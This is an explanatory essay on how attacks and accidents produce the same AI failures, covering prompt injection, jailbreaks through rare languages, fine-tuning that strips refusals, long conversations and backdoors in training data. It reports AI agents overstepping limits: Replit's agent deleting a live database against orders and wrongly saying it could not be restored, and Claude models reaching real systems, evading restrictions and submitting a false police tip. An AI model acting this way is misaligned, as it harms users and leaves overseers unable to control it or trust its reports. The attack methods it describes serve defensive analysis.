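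Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak data to an attacker. It can also leak data by accident, such as by sending a file to the wrong address, but the recipient usually won't be looking to misuse it.

It is often hard to say which permissions are excessive, because a general-purpose assistant, unlike a program that does one job, needs different ones for every request. Tiffany and colleagues point out that a tool for sending money is appropriate when the user asks to refund the person who paid them last week, but dangerous when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. If the developer removes the tool, the assistant can't make the refund. Their system, Sapien, therefore writes a new set of limits for each task.

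Some tasks also require a dangerous permission. The agent in the shop example needs permission to delete customer records to do its job. If the shop keeps test and real customers in one table and the database can only grant access to whole tables, any login that can delete the test records can also delete the real ones. The shop would have to reorganise its data or rely on the employee's confirmation.

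Concern about excessive agency is growing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in the edition of OWASP's list published in August 2026, while prompt injection stayed first. Listing the two separately helps in choosing repairs, but a single incident can belong under both. The email attack, for example, works only if the model obeys the planted message and has a tool that can send the reply.

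### A deleted database and a tampered extension

Two incidents in July 2025 show how similar the damage can be. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming service. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then said, wrongly, that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

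In the same month, an attacker got a change accepted into the public code of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, with instructions for the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon then distributed the change in an official version of the assistant's extension for a popular code editor. Amazon said that an error in the planted code kept it from running and that no customers' resources were affected.

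In both cases, the agent could delete valuable data on its own. Replit's agent had access to the live database while the application was still under development. Lemkin's order to change nothing was only more text in the agent's context, and nothing outside the model enforced it. After the incident, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, an agent working on the development copy can't delete the live data, whether it makes a mistake or follows a planted note.

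The two cases are less alike in the model's role. The instructions in the Amazon Q extension came with the assistant's own software, not from a web page or email the agent read. A model that perfectly separated its user's instructions from other people's documents might therefore still have followed them. Amazon needed to control who could change its code, but that would not have helped Lemkin. Tighter limits on deletion would have helped in both cases.

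### Agents that keep going

AI agents continued to do damage in 2026, both with and without an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues mention agents that emptied users' inboxes, deleted live databases, attacked outside systems and ran attacker-controlled commands. Several of the more detailed public accounts come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and describe damage done without an attacker.

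Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it real internet access. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models.

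A false statement made by mistake helped trigger these cases. Someone who wanted an agent to break into a real system could make the same statement deliberately, although a released model's safeguards might stop the agent. Claude also had internet access, a permission the task didn't need. If the network had really been closed, Claude couldn't have reached an outside system, whether the false statement was a mistake or a lie.

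Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. A fourth turned up in a set that this search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from a much wider range of tests and training. It flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access for closer review and found nothing else as severe. The four serious cases amount to roughly 1 in 120 million transcripts.

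The rate can be far higher under other conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, which was then its standard practice but no longer is, and the safeguards against hacking were off.

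These two figures measure slightly different things, since the scan looked for cases of a certain severity and the institute's figure includes every run with such an action. But the gap is so wide that an average over all of an agent's work is a poor guide to how it will behave on one type of task. An attacker who can influence an agent's task or surroundings can try to recreate the conditions in which it fails most often.

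Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less severe behaviour on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude used a flaw in a server's software to run commands on it, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that was restricted or required a fee, and got round limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal impact.

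Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form there saying that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic almost three months later. The request set hardly any limits, so its wording may have contributed to the accident as much as the model did. A tool that could fill in forms but not submit them would have prevented the false tip.

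According to Fortune, Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Tiffany and colleagues cite a similar case from elsewhere. A web-browsing agent got a "not found" result during a search, so it collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

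Persistence differs from confusing data with instructions, since the agent may understand what its user wants and go too far to achieve it. An attacker could still exploit this. Someone who controls a website could deliberately return a "not found" error and leave a tempting alternative nearby for an agent to take, though none of these accounts describes such an attack. Training an agent to stop at every obstacle would prevent this, but anyone who could create an obstacle could then halt the agent, just as a cone on the hood halts a robotaxi. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make this kind of overreach less likely.

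### Two test sets that include both causes

Most tests of agents cover either attacks or ordinary mistakes. OS-Harm, a set of 150 desktop tasks that Kuntz and colleagues published in 2025, covers both, with a separate section for each of three sources of harm. In the first, the user asks for something harmful. In the second, an attacker plants text to redirect the agent. In the third, the user's request is innocent but gives the agent a chance to make a serious mistake.

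The agents in the study, which ran on models such as o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, complied with many of the harmful requests. They were also fairly vulnerable to planted text, and occasionally did something unsafe on an innocent task. These results don't show that attacks cause more harm than accidents in practice, because the share of innocent tasks that go wrong depends on how risky the researchers made them, and agents are given innocent tasks far more often than they encounter planted text. The planted texts were fixed in advance, so an attacker who revised them after each failure would probably succeed more often.

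Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, looked at single actions instead of whole tasks. They count an action as "misaligned" if it fails any of three conditions:

- The agent takes it to serve the user's request, and not in response to someone else's instructions.
- It has no unauthorised or undesired consequences.
- It plausibly contributes to the user's task, directly or indirectly.

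An action passes if it is a genuine attempt to do what the user wants, even if it is slow or unsuccessful. "Off-task action" is a plainer name for an action that doesn't pass.

Ning and colleagues built MisActBench, a dataset of 2,264 actions from 558 runs, to test DeAction, a program that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. Three people labelled each action independently, with high agreement (0.84, where 1 is perfect). They judged 1,264 actions to be on task and 1,000 off task. Of the off-task actions, 562 followed malicious instructions, 210 caused harm without an attack, and 228 were irrelevant to the task but harmless.

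In the shop example, the same call, which deletes both groups, would be categorised as malicious in one run and unintended in the other. The gerbil case is harder to categorise because the chatbot failed the first condition by following instructions that didn't come from its user, but those instructions weren't malicious. Ning and colleagues would presumably label it as irrelevant behaviour, or as unintended harm if the chatbot had deleted something. Accidental prompt injection therefore has no category of its own, so these counts can't show how common it is.

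The counts don't measure how often attacks and accidents happen in practice either. For the attacks, Ning and colleagues ran agents on four existing test sets, including OS-Harm, and kept only the runs in which the attack succeeded. Harmful accidents were too rare to collect in large numbers from normal use, so the researchers made some. They took a successful run on an innocent task and had a language model choose an unintended goal that fit it, such as deleting a particular file, from 13 types of risk. An agent then carried out that goal as a separate task, and the researchers inserted its actions into the original run. The ratio of 562 to 210 depends on how many runs of each kind they collected or made, and how many actions each run contained.

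This method also makes the artificial accidents resemble attacks. The agent that deleted the file was following an order to delete it. In a real accident, the agent might hesitate, check the wrong folder or delete only part of what it meant to. A program that detects both kinds of off-task action in MisActBench may do so partly because the agent was following an order in both cases, and it may do less well on real accidents.

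Counts of real incidents avoid these problems but have others. OWASP (2026) says it used research on thousands of real-world security incidents to compile its new list of risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine, if OWASP ranked risks by the number of incidents alone, prompt injection would not make the top ten, while misinformation, which often comes from hallucinations or ambiguous requests, would be near the top. OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to companies working hard to stop it, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried, or if companies had recorded some attacks as ordinary mistakes because the logs looked the same.

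## Why does safety training break down in the same places for ordinary users and for attackers?

Even without tools, a chat model can do harm, for example by explaining how to make a weapon, so developers train chat models to refuse some requests. This safety training tends to be less effective in languages with little training data, after fine-tuning, and late in long conversations. Attackers can deliberately create the same three conditions that ordinary users encounter by chance.

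### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train a chat model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web. This teaches it languages and skills, along with knowledge that could help someone do harm. A much smaller second stage shapes how it answers. The model first learns to imitate replies people have written, including refusals of harmful requests. Then it produces replies of its own, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

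A model learns what to refuse from examples, so it refuses most reliably when a request resembles them. Its pre-training data is far broader than those examples. A model may have read enough Bengali to answer a question in it, but have seen hardly any refusals in Bengali. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses Wei and colleagues' term for this, "mismatched generalization", which means that the model's abilities extend to areas that its safety training doesn't reach.

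"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" describes two ways that safety training fails. In "mismatched generalization", the training doesn't cover a kind of input that the model can otherwise handle. In "competing objectives", something else the model has learned to do, such as following instructions, conflicts with its training to refuse. A jailbreak, which is a request written to make a model give help that it was trained to refuse, can exploit either problem, but an ordinary user is much more likely to run into mismatched generalization.

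### Languages with little training data

Deng and colleagues tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, with and without a deliberate attack. They had native speakers translate 315 harmful English requests into nine languages, including Chinese, Italian, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They sent each request on its own (the "unintentional" case) and with a popular English jailbreak from the web added (the "intentional" case). The table gives the share of unsafe replies from each model.

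| Case | Model | English | Average of the nine other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | ChatGPT | 0.63% | 10.19% |
| Unintentional | GPT-4 | 0.95% | 5.96% |
| Intentional | ChatGPT | 72.06% | 80.92% |
| Intentional | GPT-4 | 28.25% | 40.71% |

When users weren't trying to bypass safety training, the models failed more often in languages that were rarer on the web. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 4.34 per cent of the time in the three most common languages, 14.92 per cent in the three rarest, and 28.25 per cent in Bengali. In one example, ChatGPT responded safely when asked in English and Chinese about hiding self-harm, but tended to give unsafe answers in Thai and Swahili.

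An attacker can exploit this gap without a jailbreak by putting the request through a translation program. Machine translations drew unsafe replies slightly more often than human ones, at an average rate of 11.15 per cent. The attacker can also keep trying other languages. ChatGPT gave an unsafe reply in at least one of the nine languages for 44.76 per cent of the requests. That figure would be above 60 per cent if failures in different languages were independent, so the same requests must tend to draw unsafe replies in several languages.

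The English jailbreak seems to work mainly by a different mechanism, because the rarity of the language made much less difference once Deng and colleagues added it. When they translated the jailbreak too, ChatGPT's unsafe rate fell from 80.92 to 58.66 per cent, with the largest falls in the rarest languages. They suggest that the model didn't fully understand the translated instructions. If so, poor ability in a language would make a harmful request without a jailbreak more likely to succeed, but a translated jailbreak less likely to.

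### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might answer a harmful request in Swahili because it doesn't recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm but doesn't refuse. The replies alone can't show which. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) examined the internals of three small open models. These models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in ten common languages but only 43.9 per cent in six rare ones.

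As a model reads a request x, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h(x). The team averaged these lists over harmful requests in the common languages, did the same for harmless requests, and subtracted the second average from the first. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction, v, that points from harmless towards harmful. The harmfulness score of a new request is

s(x) = h(x) · v,

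which measures how far the request lies in that direction. Removing the direction from a model's calculations made it stop refusing most harmful requests, so the direction affects refusals as well as predicting which requests are harmful.

Harmful requests in the rare languages still scored higher than harmless ones. In most languages, a random harmful request outscored a random harmless one at least 85 per cent of the time. But harmful requests scored lower in rare languages than in common ones, and fewer scored high enough for the models to refuse. Artificially raising the scores often made the models refuse again, though not always.

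This score doesn't depend on who sends the request. A Swahili speaker and an attacker with a translation program can type the same sentence, and the model processes it the same way. So for plain translated requests, the accidental failure and the attack have the same trigger and mechanism.

One repair should also work for both ordinary users and attackers. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples to set a separate threshold for each rare language, then raised or removed the harmfulness signal based on that threshold. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. In 2023, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on 500 examples in ten languages, which worked better against accidental failures than against attacks. It cut the unsafe rate from 10.19 to 3.95 per cent for plain requests, but only from 80.92 to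 60 per cent with the jailbreak, as one would expect if the jailbreak also exploits something else.

### How large is the language gap now?

The strongest models have largely closed the safety gap between English and other widely tested languages. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got the top safety score of 1.00 both in English alone and across four languages including English. Most of the other twelve models scored slightly lower across the four languages than in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53. Since English makes up a quarter of the four-language set, the model averaged about 0.49 in the other three.

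Refusal rates can still be much lower in rarer languages. *LSR* (2026) reports that they fell from about 90 per cent in English to between 35 and 55 per cent in four West African languages.

Translation can also weaken an attack. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on harmful requests that experts had written with jailbreak tactics. On a 100-point scale, the replies were about 10 points less harmful in Korean than in English. When the team removed the jailbreak tactics, the closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but the open ones became less safe in Korean than in English. As in the 2023 experiment, translation seems to make the jailbreak less effective, so a test that uses only jailbreaks could miss the safety gap that ordinary speakers face.

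More safety training in other languages can make a model refuse too much. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B was among the models that refused harmful requests most firmly, but it also refused 32 to 45 per cent of harmless requests on similar subjects. A few models, such as Qwen3.5-27B on one of the tests, resisted attacks without refusing so many harmless requests.

### Fine-tuning

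Companies fine-tune chat models to make them better at particular jobs. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how this affects refusals in Meta's open model Llama-2 and in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's paid service. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that got a 5.

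Researchers imitated a well-meaning customer by fine-tuning models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of harmless instructions and answers. Alpaca raised GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent, and Dolly raised it from 4.5 to 23.9 per cent. Llama-2's rate rose from below 1 per cent to 16.1 per cent with Alpaca and 12.1 per cent with Dolly. The researchers imitated an attacker by fine-tuning on harmful requests with harmful answers. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten of these cost less than $0.20 and raised its rate from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent.

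Screening what customers upload can miss an attack, even though these two kinds of data are easy to tell apart. The team also wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful but taught the model to put obedience first. These examples raised GPT-3.5's rate from 0 to 87.3 per cent, and none of the filters the team tried flagged them. An attacker may not even have to write any examples. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), He and colleagues weakened a model's refusals with ordinary harmless examples, chosen because the model processes them much as it does harmful ones. A company that found such a file could not tell whether a careless customer or an attacker had put it together.

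### The first few words of a reply

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), some of the same researchers explain both the accident and the attack by arguing that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Llama-2 opened 96.1 per cent of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A version of Llama-2 without safety training gave harmful replies 68.6 per cent of the time. When the team made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate dropped to 2.1 per cent, because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

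The probability that a model gives a harmful reply is the probability that it starts by complying, multiplied by the probability that it continues harmfully from there. Suppose these are 0.8 and 0.9 before safety training, which gives 0.72. If the training lowers the first number to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the product is 0.0009 and the model looks very safe. If fine-tuning later raises the first number to 0.3, the product rises to 0.27, even though the model learned nothing new about causing harm. A customer's harmless data may well have this effect, since its replies typically go straight to the answer.

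The second stage of training does little to teach the model anything deeper. People who write example replies don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening for the ratings to penalise.

The team tested the explanation by fine-tuning models with a penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens (words or parts of words). The table shows the share of harmful replies from Llama-2 and from Gemma, an open Google model.

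| Fine-tuning data | Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | Llama-2 | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Harmless summaries of dialogues | Llama-2 | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| 100 harmful examples | Gemma | 1.8% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Harmless summaries of dialogues | Gemma | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

With the penalty, Llama-2 still learned to summarise almost as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. The same penalty prevented most of the damage from both the harmless summaries and the attack data, which is good evidence that the accident and the attack share a mechanism in this model. In Gemma, however, the harmless summaries did almost no damage even without the penalty, so a model can be vulnerable to the attack without being prone to the accident. OpenAI could build the penalty into its fine-tuning service, but an attacker who has downloaded an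 open model can leave it out.

The team also tried to make refusals deeper by training Llama-2 to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. The new model lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data still made it unsafe.

Later work suggests that the first few words of a reply are only part of the explanation. *Safety Offset Learning* describes a fine-tuning attack by Kazdan and colleagues that gets past defences protecting only the start of a reply. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations, including that refusals depend on a small share of the weights, and that fine-tuning lets a model revert towards what it learned from the much larger pre-training data.

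*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) locates the problem in the route between recognising harm and refusing. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples disrupted this route, but reduced the model's general abilities only mildly. A few safety examples could restore the refusals, which suggests that the model had still been recognising harm internally. In a different test that supports this, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open a model's turn into the middle of a reply. The model's internal state at those markers distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly the further the reply had gone.

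These results resemble what Aziz and colleagues found for rare languages, where the model also detects harm without refusing. But the cause may be different. A rare language lowers a request's harmfulness score, while fine-tuning seems to damage what happens after the model has detected the harm. Adding safety examples to the customer's data has also had mixed results. In the 2023 study, 500 such examples reduced the harmfulness rate after training on Alpaca from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent, still more than three times the original rate.

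### Long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages give an answer its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI published the statement after what it called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. It gave no failure rates and didn't explain the cause of the degradation.

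The same kind of failure occurs in real conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses chats of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply met all the study's requirements but a later reply broke at least one. These chats were chosen because they contained a failure, so they can't show how often such failures happen.

An attacker can keep trying after a model refuses. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes tests in which simulated or real pressure towards one harmful goal continued over many turns. The models gave fewer safe replies as the pressure went on, even when they had done well at the start. The study measured safety throughout each conversation, which matters because a long conversation, like a long task for an agent, offers more chances of a failure even if the model doesn't become less safe over time.

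Long conversations and fine-tuning may also worsen each other's effects on safety. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third. Models specialised for medicine ended below 4.0, though they may have been less safe for other reasons. Three turns is also much shorter than the conversations OpenAI was worried about.

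The evidence so far shows a similar decline in long conversations for ordinary users and attackers, but it doesn't establish a shared cause. The study of hostile conversations attributes the decline to persistence, not to the number of turns alone. It suggests two possible causes: models use some parts of a long text less well than others, and they tend to go along with the user, so an early concession affects later replies. A distressed person who keeps returning to the same dark thought could unintentionally trigger either one. But some of the decline may have little to do with safety. *EUDAIMONIA* cites a finding by Laban and colleagues that models do 39 per cent worse on average when a task's instructions arrive over several turns.

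Some fixes may work for ordinary users but not against attackers, or the reverse. ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, which could help someone in distress, but an attacker can ignore it. Teaching the model to consider the whole conversation should be more widely useful, since it could help the model detect both a growing crisis and a harmful plan split into innocent-looking questions. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to help ChatGPT detect signs of risk that emerge over time.

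Newer models do better in long exchanges. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that an updated GPT-5 was over 95 per cent reliable in long, difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as much more resistant to jailbreaks than the company's previous model, including over longer interactions.

### Misuse or a lack of robustness?

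One can object that jailbreaks are a misuse problem and have little to do with robustness, because the model does what the user wants and the harm comes from what the user does with the answer. On this view, a company should deal with jailbreaks by catching and banning the people who use them.

Harmless use also exposes this gap. Neither a person who asks about self-harm in Thai nor a suicidal user who has talked to the model for hours is misusing it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for high-school students and doesn't notice that it now refuses fewer harmful requests. In all these cases, the model refuses reliably only under the conditions it was trained for. This is a lack of robustness in the ordinary sense, and banning attackers would not protect these users from it.

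The objection is stronger for jailbreaks that no ordinary user would write by chance. Deng and colleagues tested one that raised ChatGPT's unsafe rate in English from 0.63 to 72.06 per cent. Their "unintentional" case also includes some misuse. The 315 requests came from earlier tests of models' safeguards, and someone who asks for help with a crime in Swahili may intend harm without knowing that the model would have refused in English. The average of 10.19 per cent therefore does not measure how often innocent people get harmful answers.

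Testers tend to treat resistance to jailbreaks as a kind of robustness. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI institutes tested two older open models in ten languages. The exercise covered "robustness to jailbreaking" alongside privacy, intellectual property and two kinds of crime. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of the five, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreak attempts.

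Some safeguards do depend on working out what the user intends. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. In 2025 the company said that it sends conversations about plans to harm others to human reviewers, who can ban the account, while ChatGPT directs people with suicidal thoughts to a hotline. These measures would do little for a Bengali speaker whom nobody has flagged and who needs the model to refuse as reliably in Bengali as in English.

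## Can a planted backdoor be told apart from a pattern learned by accident?

Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can undo a chat model's refusals. Training data can also give a model a weakness from the start, and that weakness can be exactly the same whether or not an attacker tampered with the data.

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Suppose nearly every photograph of a cow in a training set shows it in a field. A classifier can then do well by learning that grass means "cow", but it will fail on a cow standing on a beach. Nobody intended the classifier to learn this, but grass fits the training examples about as well as horns do.

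Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change what the model learns. The attacker often wants a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. To plant one in an image classifier, the attacker puts a small mark on some of the training pictures and makes sure those pictures all have the same label. During ordinary training, the model learns to associate the mark with that label. The developer tests the finished model on unmarked pictures and finds nothing wrong, but the attacker can later add the mark to a picture and get the chosen label.

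### A red square on 100 photographs

Suppose a company trains a classifier on 10,000 photographs, half labelled "dog" and half "horse". A small red square appears in the corner of 100 of them, all labelled "dog".

Suppose a company's 10,000 training pictures include 100 with a red square, all of them pictures of dogs. This could be a coincidence, because a photographer may have used an old camera that stamped a red square on every picture, and used it only at a dog show. It could also be an attack, in which someone added the square to 100 dog pictures and uploaded them to a site where the company collects its data. If the pictures and labels are the same in both cases, the company can't tell from the files alone which one happened.

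A simple classifier shows what training does with them. Let a be the evidence from the animal itself, positive for a dog and negative for a horse, and let m be 1 if the square is present and 0 if it isn't. The model computes a score

s = a + b·m

and gives the answer "dog" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The weight b starts at zero. Each time training uses a marked photograph to which the model gives a probability p of being a dog, it raises b by an amount proportional to 1 − p. All 100 marked photographs push b up, and no marked horse ever pushes it down.

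If b reaches 6, the red square can affect the score more than the animal does. A horse with a = −3 has a 5 per cent chance of being labelled "dog". Adding a red square in the corner raises its score to 3 and the chance to 95 per cent. The calculation uses only the pictures and labels, so the result is the same whether the photographer or the attacker supplied them.

Suppose a company notices that all 100 training pictures marked with a small square are labeled "dog". If half of all the training pictures show dogs and the square is unrelated to the label, the chance of this happening is about 1 in 10^30, so something must have linked the two. An attacker could have done it, but so could a camera that adds the square to its pictures and was used only at a dog show. To tell which, the company needs evidence from outside the data, such as records of who uploaded the pictures.

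This case meets all three tests for a shared weakness. A red sign in the corner of a photograph could trigger the failure by chance, the mechanism is the same as in a deliberate attack, and removing the square from the training pictures would fix both problems.

Attackers can do better than this by marking pictures of horses and labelling them "dog". When a marked picture clearly shows a dog, the model soon learns to recognise it from the animal, and once p is 0.95, the picture pushes b up by only 0.05 units. With a marked horse, p starts near 0.05, so the push is about 0.95 units, or 19 times as strong. But anyone who looks through the pictures will see horses with the wrong label. The developer would want to correct these even if they were honest mistakes, which look the same.

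### Why every detector needs an assumption

Many defences treat poisoned pictures as outliers, examples that don't fit the rest of the data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that this can't work in general, because a defender who assumes nothing about the data or the attack can't tell a backdoor trigger from any other feature that helps to predict a label.

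In one demonstration, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet. The altered pictures were fairly realistic and still correctly labelled, but a model trained on them was more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. An attacker may not even need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers to pictures of other things makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to answer "deer".

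The tennis ball is the weaker example, since a picture with a tennis ball in it does show a tennis ball. Antlers are also a sensible way to recognise a deer. But these examples still support the main argument, because whether a pattern is a useful clue, a shortcut or a backdoor depends on what people want the model to rely on, which isn't recorded in the training data.

Khaddaj and colleagues then propose an assumption of their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature is anything that is either present in a picture or absent from it. Let g(k) be the model's average output on pictures with the feature, after training on exactly k other pictures that have it. The output here measures how far the labelled answer leads the alternatives. The strength of the feature is

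s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more example helps. Pictures of a rare breed of dog make a strong feature, because each new one noticeably improves the model's accuracy on that breed. One more picture with some sky in it changes very little. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger, by some margin, than any other feature that occurs in equally many pictures.

The reason for this assumption is that a backdoor has to be strong to work. A model trained without the marked pictures doesn't respond to the trigger, but one trained on all of them does, so somewhere in between, each extra picture must make a large difference. If some natural feature is stronger than the backdoor, an attacker could use it as a trigger instead, so the defender has at least as much reason to worry about it.

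The detector looks for a group of training pictures that strongly reinforce one another:

1. Train 100,000 models, each on a random half of the training set.
2. From the results, estimate how much the presence of each training picture changes the output on every other picture.
3. Search for the group whose members help each other most. An exact search would take far too long, so the program starts with a random group and swaps pictures in and out as long as this improves the total. It does this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes.
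4. Remove the tenth of the pictures that turn up most often in these groups, and train a new model on the rest.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the detector on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, each of which put a trigger in between 1.5 and 10 per cent of the training pictures. Without a defence, the models' accuracy on pictures with the trigger was between 11 and 76 per cent. The least damaging attack used correct labels and marked few pictures. After the detector removed the suspicious pictures, this accuracy was between 83 and 85 per cent for all eight attacks. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

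One attack was hard to detect because it was so strong. It put the trigger in 5 per cent of the pictures, so models trained on half of the data already learned the backdoor fully, and adding one more picture with the trigger made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero. The detector worked only after the researchers trained the models on 30 per cent of the data instead, which a defender who didn't know about the attack might not think to do.

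The detector also doesn't identify why a feature is strong. When 1.5 per cent of 50,000 pictures (750) are poisoned, it removes 5,000, so at least 85 per cent of the pictures it removes are unpoisoned. On untampered data, it might usefully remove an accidental shortcut, but it might instead remove the only pictures of a rare breed of dog.

### Jeans, fences and chairs

A trigger can be an ordinary object. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two large image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that often appear alongside many other things. They found objects including jeans, chain-link fences, doormats, wheels and chairs. Jeans, for example, appear in pictures of guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and skateboards.

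These objects don't work as triggers until someone changes the labels. When the team trained models on the correctly labelled Open Images pictures, the objects never produced the target label. Jeans, for example, appeared with so many kinds of things that the model did not learn to connect them with any one label. The team then changed the label on every picture containing the trigger object to the target label, and these pictures made up a fifth of the training data. The new models gave the target label to 68 per cent of test pictures containing the object, and their accuracy on other pictures fell from 79 to 72 per cent.

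Four standard defences did badly against these backdoors. The best one identified about 65 per cent of the poisoned pictures, but removing the pictures it flagged and retraining the model made the attack only 4 per cent less successful on average. An attacker with such a backdoor doesn't need to edit any pictures later, because wearing jeans is enough to trigger it. Innocent people wearing jeans would also trigger it often, which might lead the developer to discover it. Wenger and colleagues left out triggers such as hands and eyes because they appear in pictures too often by accident.

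*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) provides better evidence of backdoors that nobody planted. Tao, Wang and colleagues downloaded 56 normally trained models from the internet and looked for natural equivalents of 20 kinds of planted backdoor. They found 315, covering most of the 20 kinds. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315. This fits the argument that every detector depends on assumptions, since a scanner designed around what attackers usually do can miss an equally effective pattern that arose another way.

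IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, ran into the same problem in TrojAI, its programme to detect backdoors, or "Trojans", in finished models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that models often develop "natural Trojans" from shortcuts such as associating cows with grass, which makes it harder to tell a flawed model from one that somebody has attacked. The programme's most successful method, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model to find a pattern that sets off the bad behaviour. Some of the programme's methods can therefore also help find and fix accidental flaws. Nobody has found a way to remove a Trojan completely without harming the model's normal performance, and traditional detection methods are too slow for large language models.

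### Backdoors that need a key

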